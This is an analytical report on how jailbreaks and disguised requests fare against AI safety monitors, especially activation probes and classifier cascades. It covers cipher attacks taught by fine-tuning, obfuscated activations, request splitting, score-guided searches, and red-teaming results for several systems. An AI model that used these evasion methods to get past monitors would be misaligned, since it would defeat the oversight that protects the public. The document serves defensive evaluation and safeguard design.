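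Verified users also give up some privacy. Organisations without an exemption must let Anthropic retain their data so that the company can look for misuse and people can review automated flags. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Eduard Kovacs, 2026) reports that a possible alternative entered public beta in November. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while conversations stay in the customer's cloud. Anthropic plans to let eligible members of the verification program use it once it is generally available.

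Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked. The program changes only the cyber safeguards, so it does not help biologists whom the biology classifiers keep interrupting.

### What a block can reveal

CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes how a safeguard meant to keep a model from helping attackers can unexpectedly alert defenders to a weakness in their code. If a model reviews a hundred files without trouble but the safeguard blocks it on one, that file is worth examining more closely.

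Reducing false alarms spares legitimate users and also makes each remaining block stronger evidence that a file contains a serious weakness. Suppose that 10% of files contain one, and that the safeguards interrupt the review of 60% of those files and 5% of the others. A blocked file then has a 57% chance of containing a weakness. If better classifiers reduce the false alarms from 5% to 1%, the chance rises to 87%.

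Attackers can use the same signal on public code or code they have copied. They would still have to find the weakness and work out how to exploit it, but they would know where to look. A vaguer message would hide less than it seems to, because attackers could still learn where to look from the interruption itself. Switching to a weaker model without telling the user would hide more, but legitimate users would get worse answers without knowing why.

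## Can jailbreaks evade a monitor that reads activations?

Attackers can probably evade a probe if they can try often enough or see how it scores them. Disguises that fool text classifiers often fail against probes, but nearly all the published tests use attacks that were not designed to evade probes. The main exception is Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people attacked a complete cascade and found one serious weakness. That is a good result, but a single discovery is too little evidence to show that the system is safer than its predecessors.

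### Why a disguise may fail

A disguised request must get past the monitor, but the model still has to understand it to answer it. In the riddle about hydrochloric acid, a filter that reads only the answer finds harmless verse. But to write that answer, the model has to work out what "winter's breath" stands for, so the meaning is somewhere in its activations, where a probe may detect it.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recommend activation monitors partly because they consider them harder to bypass than text filters in many cases. They reason that the monitor depends on the model's own understanding of its response. Google's results fit this view, since its selected probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash.

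The argument doesn't cover every attack. If someone splits a harmful project into questions that are each harmless on their own, the model can answer each one without inferring the project's purpose. The activations then contain no sign of that purpose for a monitor to detect.

### Why a probe can miss what the model knows

Even when the model represents the harmful meaning, a linear probe may miss it, because the probe's score depends on only one direction in the space of possible activations. In the earlier example, activations of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a bias of −1 gave a logit of 0.5. If a change of wording lowered the first activation from 2 to 1.6, the logit would fall to −0.1. The other two activations would be unchanged, and the model could still use them to understand the question.

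Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, so they can hold far more meaning that the probe doesn't detect. More elaborate probes detect more of it, but the Iris probe still compresses 5,120 numbers to 64 features.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) found that inputs optimised against monitors that read activations can often evade them while the model still behaves harmfully. This is possible even though attackers can change activations only through the input, and each change to the input shifts many activations at once, including ones the model needs for a useful answer.

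### Ciphers taught through fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data. A malicious customer can use training examples that look harmless to teach the model a cipher, and then send it harmful questions in that cipher. Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested whether a probe could catch the enciphered questions. (It did not screen the fine-tuning data.)

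The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3.1 70B, some on ciphers and others on ordinary tasks such as answering questions about proteins. They then trained one linear probe on activations from several of these copies. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each monitor caught when the prompts were encoded in three ciphers that were not in the probe's training data.

| Cipher | Probe | Prompted Claude model | Fine-tuned model checking its own input | OpenAI's moderation classifier |
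|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version of a familiar letter substitution | 96.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Message hidden in poetry | 99.3% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 0.2% |
| Substitution from an unfamiliar family | 99.5% | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |

The probe was clearly better than the prompted Claude model only on the poetry, which looks like ordinary text. Claude could flag letter substitutions without decoding them because they look strange and the researchers had told it to watch for ciphers.

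The benchmark has no harmless enciphered prompts, so the probe could have succeeded by recognising a cipher, or some trace of the malicious fine-tuning, without detecting harm. A probe that recognises ciphers would still be useful to a company that wants to ban them, but the result is weak evidence that probes can detect the meaning of disguised prompts.

A probe trained only on plain text was much worse at catching harm in ciphers. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, that a harmful question produces the same activations however a user disguises it. If it did, training on plain text should have been enough. Adding a single family of ciphers to the training data sharply improved the results, even on ciphers the probe had never seen.

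Youstra and colleagues also looked for other directions that reveal harm by fitting a probe, removing the direction it used, and fitting a new probe to what remained, repeating this 500 times. The first 100 probes all separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, and later ones stayed better than chance until about the 300th. An attacker who avoids one direction may therefore leave plenty of evidence along others, but a probe that reads only that direction would miss it. A company could train several probes on different directions, although the researchers didn't test this or any attack aimed at their probe. An easy distinction, such as cipher versus plain text, might also show up along many more directions than harm does in ordinary traffic.

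### What the attacker can see

How easily someone can evade a probe depends on what they learn from each failed attempt.

| Access | What a failed attempt reveals | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | That the service stopped the exchange, and roughly where | Any user of a hosted model |
| Probe scores | How close the attempt came to the threshold | An insider, or a user of a service that returns scores |
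| Model and probe weights | How each part of the input affects the score | Anyone who can download both |

An attacker who sees only refusals learns very little from each attempt. In a cascade, they can't tell whether the probe or the text classifier caused the refusal. They can still make progress with enough attempts. Timm and colleagues note that methods which search against a live system can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop improving, although the search takes a lot of resources.

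Attackers can find a jailbreak more easily if they can see the monitor's scores. If a change to the prompt lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.80, the service still blocks the request, but the attacker knows that the change helped. Companies therefore have good reason to hide scores from users and to limit which employees can query them.

Developers may want to give trusted testers more access than a real attacker would have, because a system that withstands a better-informed attacker has some margin of safety. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the two government testing bodies access to its systems at several stages of development.

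Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the probe, so probes protect only hosted models. FAR.AI showed how useful an open model without safeguards can be when it used a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights are public, to write harmful test questions. The largest open models are a little better protected in practice, because they need expensive hardware, and someone who can't afford it has to use a host that may run a probe.

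Fine-tuning access doesn't fit neatly into the table because the customer never sees the weights but can change the model whose activations the probe reads. The probe in the cipher study worked on copies of the model it had not been trained on, but nobody had fine-tuned those copies to defeat the probe.

### People against Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack the four systems described earlier. Each participant tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

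A language model graded the answers with a checklist based on what a model without safeguards would say. An answer counted as harmful if it earned at least half as many points as the unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues call a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Finds per 100,000 attempts | Strategies that answered all eight |
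|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

The cascade with a probe had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. However, it also faced the fewest attempts. At the older cascade's rate, the expected number of finds in 198,000 attempts is

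198,000 × 0.88 / 100,000 ≈ 1.7

If finds occur independently, the chance of seeing one or none is then about 48%. At the oldest system's rate, the expected number of finds is 3.7 and the chance of seeing one or none is about 12%. The single find is therefore weak evidence that the newest system is more robust than the oldest, and almost no evidence that it is more robust than the older cascade. A 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from nearly zero to about 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the measured rates of all three predecessors. The red-teamers would have had to make about 540,000 attempts for the chance of one or no finds at the older cascade's rate to fall below 5%.

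The comparison with the two oldest systems has other problems. Before testing the cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions and the checklists used to grade them, and moved more of the reward to strategies that answered every question. The systems also protected different Claude models. Some of these changes probably helped attackers, and others may have reduced the number of partial successes attackers reported.

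Anthropic's team also points out that the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest find against any other system. This comparison favors the system with only one find, because the fastest of five or thirteen will usually be quicker than a single one. Vulnerabilities in the older cascade took 33 hours to find on average, so 30 hours is not unusually long.

Similarly, the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak means only that no strategy got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The paper also defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a strategy that works on most questions in a domain, and the one high-risk vulnerability would meet that definition.

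A universal jailbreak for the cascade with a probe may exist even though the bounty programme found none. The programme's participants also found none for the older cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues do not report a comparable result for the cascade with a probe.

The test measured the whole cascade, so its results don't show how much the probe contributed compared with the text classifier or Claude's own refusals. But it is the most realistic published test of a system with a probe, because the attackers were working against a live system and could adapt to its refusals. The results suggest that finding a broad jailbreak takes many hours of skilled work if the attacker sees only refusals.

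### What a disguise costs the attacker

A jailbreak that evades the monitor may still produce a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguise the response. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Guessing would give about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

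This loss helps defenders, because a wrong step in a weapons recipe can ruin the result. It may help probes in particular, because a disguise heavy enough to keep the meaning out of the activations might also leave the model unable to use that meaning. Nobody has published a test of whether disguises that hide the meaning from a probe also make the model's answers worse, and these attacks targeted older text classifiers, not a probe.

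The large difference between the two attacks is a reason for caution. Timm and colleagues expect that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less. They also cite newer research finding that the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so a company shouldn't rely on it.

### Recorded attacks on Beam

Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks from Shade, an automated red-teaming agent built by the security company Gray Swan. Shade had attacked Beam 15,507 times, trying to obtain 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The Iris probe cut the success rate of the replayed attacks from 8.27% to 0.56%.

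That is a 93% reduction, but it is less reassuring if an attacker has one fixed goal. Before the replay, Shade had succeeded at least once on 77 of the 88 behaviours. With the probe, 16 behaviours still had at least one success that was never flagged. All 87 missed attacks were on these 16 behaviours, an average of more than five each. The probe therefore seems weaker against some harmful goals, and an attacker with one of those goals would succeed much more often than the 0.56% suggests.

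Shade adapted its attacks to Beam but not to the probe. An attacker who could see the probe's decisions would drop the approaches it flagged and develop the 87 it missed, so the success rate would probably rise. The attacks may also have been fairly similar to the probe's training conversations, since Gray Swan supplied some of them.

### Google's adaptive tests

Google's researchers gave a language model up to ten turns to disguise a harmful request. After each turn, they told it whether it had got past the monitor and whether the response was harmful, so that it could learn from failed attempts. They ran this 20 times for each of 100 requests.

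Ten independent first attempts succeeded more often than ten attempts in which the attacker learned from the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues therefore used single rewrites for their final test set, although they still call it adaptive red-teaming. These rewrites are the story attacks from the earlier comparisons, so the probe's results on them only show how well it detects a one-off disguise. They don't test it against an attacker who keeps adjusting to the probe.

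An automated search for better instructions to the attacking model raised its success rate on a single attempt from 20% to 26%. An attempt counted as a success only if it got past the monitor and drew a response at least as harmful as one from a Gemini model without safety training. If every request had the same 26% chance each time, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 95% of the time. Some requests are much harder than others, so the real figure would be lower, but repeated attempts are still a serious threat.

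Feedback may have failed to help in Google's test more because the attacker was weak than because the defence was strong. Reflection AI compared a more flexible attacking agent with PAIR, an established method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt in response to feedback. Both used the same language model to attack Beam, whose defences were held constant. The agent achieved half of 100 harmful goals with 30 queries per goal, while PAIR needed 131. With 256 queries per goal, the agent achieved 84% and PAIR 54%. The attacker's method can make a large difference, so a monitor that withstands one automated attacker may not withstand another.

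Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be extremely hard or even impossible.

### An outside test of hosted models

FAR.AI's July 2026 test shows how much hosted models differ. Timm and colleagues combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the questions in any one of five domains: cyberattacks, explosives, chemical weapons, biological weapons, and radiological or nuclear weapons.

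| Model | Universal jailbreaks among random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These results reflect each company's whole set of safeguards more than any one monitor, so they don't show that probes account for the zeros. Anthropic and OpenAI both use probes, but GPT-5.5, which predates the probes in OpenAI's cyber defences, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test. Google had announced probes in user-facing versions of Gemini six months earlier, but only against cyberattacks, and FAR.AI tested Gemini through its API.

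The zeros also don't rule out attacks that work. When none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so thousands could work even if the true rate is well below 0.3%. All the attacks were fixed in advance, and FAR.AI left methods that adapt to the target for a later version.

### Making evasion harder

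Combining a probe with a text classifier forces an attacker to fool two monitors that tend to make different mistakes. In a cascade, however, the text classifier reads only what the probe escalates, so the attacker only has to fool the probe. Suppose the classifier would give an attack a logit of +6. If both monitors read everything and the system used Anthropic's weights with a blocking threshold of 0, the attacker would have to push the probe's logit below about −4.9. In a cascade with the invented escalation threshold of −1 from the earlier example, the attacker would only have to push it just below −1.

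A low escalation threshold makes evasion harder. For its older cascade, Anthropic set the first threshold so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. An operator could also send the text classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe does not flag. In a system like Anthropic's, this would raise the share of traffic that the classifier checks from 5.5% to about 6.4%. If someone found a way past the probe and used it in 100 exchanges, the classifier would have a 63% chance of checking at least one of them.

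Randomness can also help attackers if it affects which requests get through, because they could repeat a request until it succeeds. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds for this reason. If a monitor runs extra checks at random, a block needs some lasting consequence, such as an account review, or the attacker could just try again.

Red-teaming gives developers new attacks, and they can quickly retrain a probe on them. The cipher study suggests that training on a few examples of a new disguise can also protect against related ones. Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so companies are automating more of this work. Reflection AI already trains Iris partly on automated attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues list automated red-teaming as a way to improve their training data.

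In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aimed to have, by January 1, 2027, red-teaming that outperforms the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. It recorded the goal as complete on October 19, 2026, after building an automated system. In November, its researchers published a post on automated red-teaming. Alfano and colleagues say this work resembles theirs in that both can test whether an attacker gets a model to reveal forbidden information or an agent to carry out a forbidden task.

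Automated attackers can have blind spots. At Google, an automated search learned to crash the server with extremely long prompts because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Cunningham and colleagues still consider regular human red-teaming essential. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, so testers need to attack the complete service, not just the probe.

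Account-level action limits how long an attacker can keep searching. Anthropic's red-teamers made 198,000 attempts for one high-risk find, but the programme invited them to keep trying after refusals, whereas a real attacker would risk losing the account. The count includes only participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, which excluded people using the programme for something else. That cutoff is at least 100 times the refusal rate on ordinary traffic. Five refusals would take about 10,000 exchanges at the ordinary rate and about 100 at the cutoff.

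An attacker can spread attempts over many accounts, so this defence works best when new accounts are hard to get and the company can link accounts that belong to the same person.
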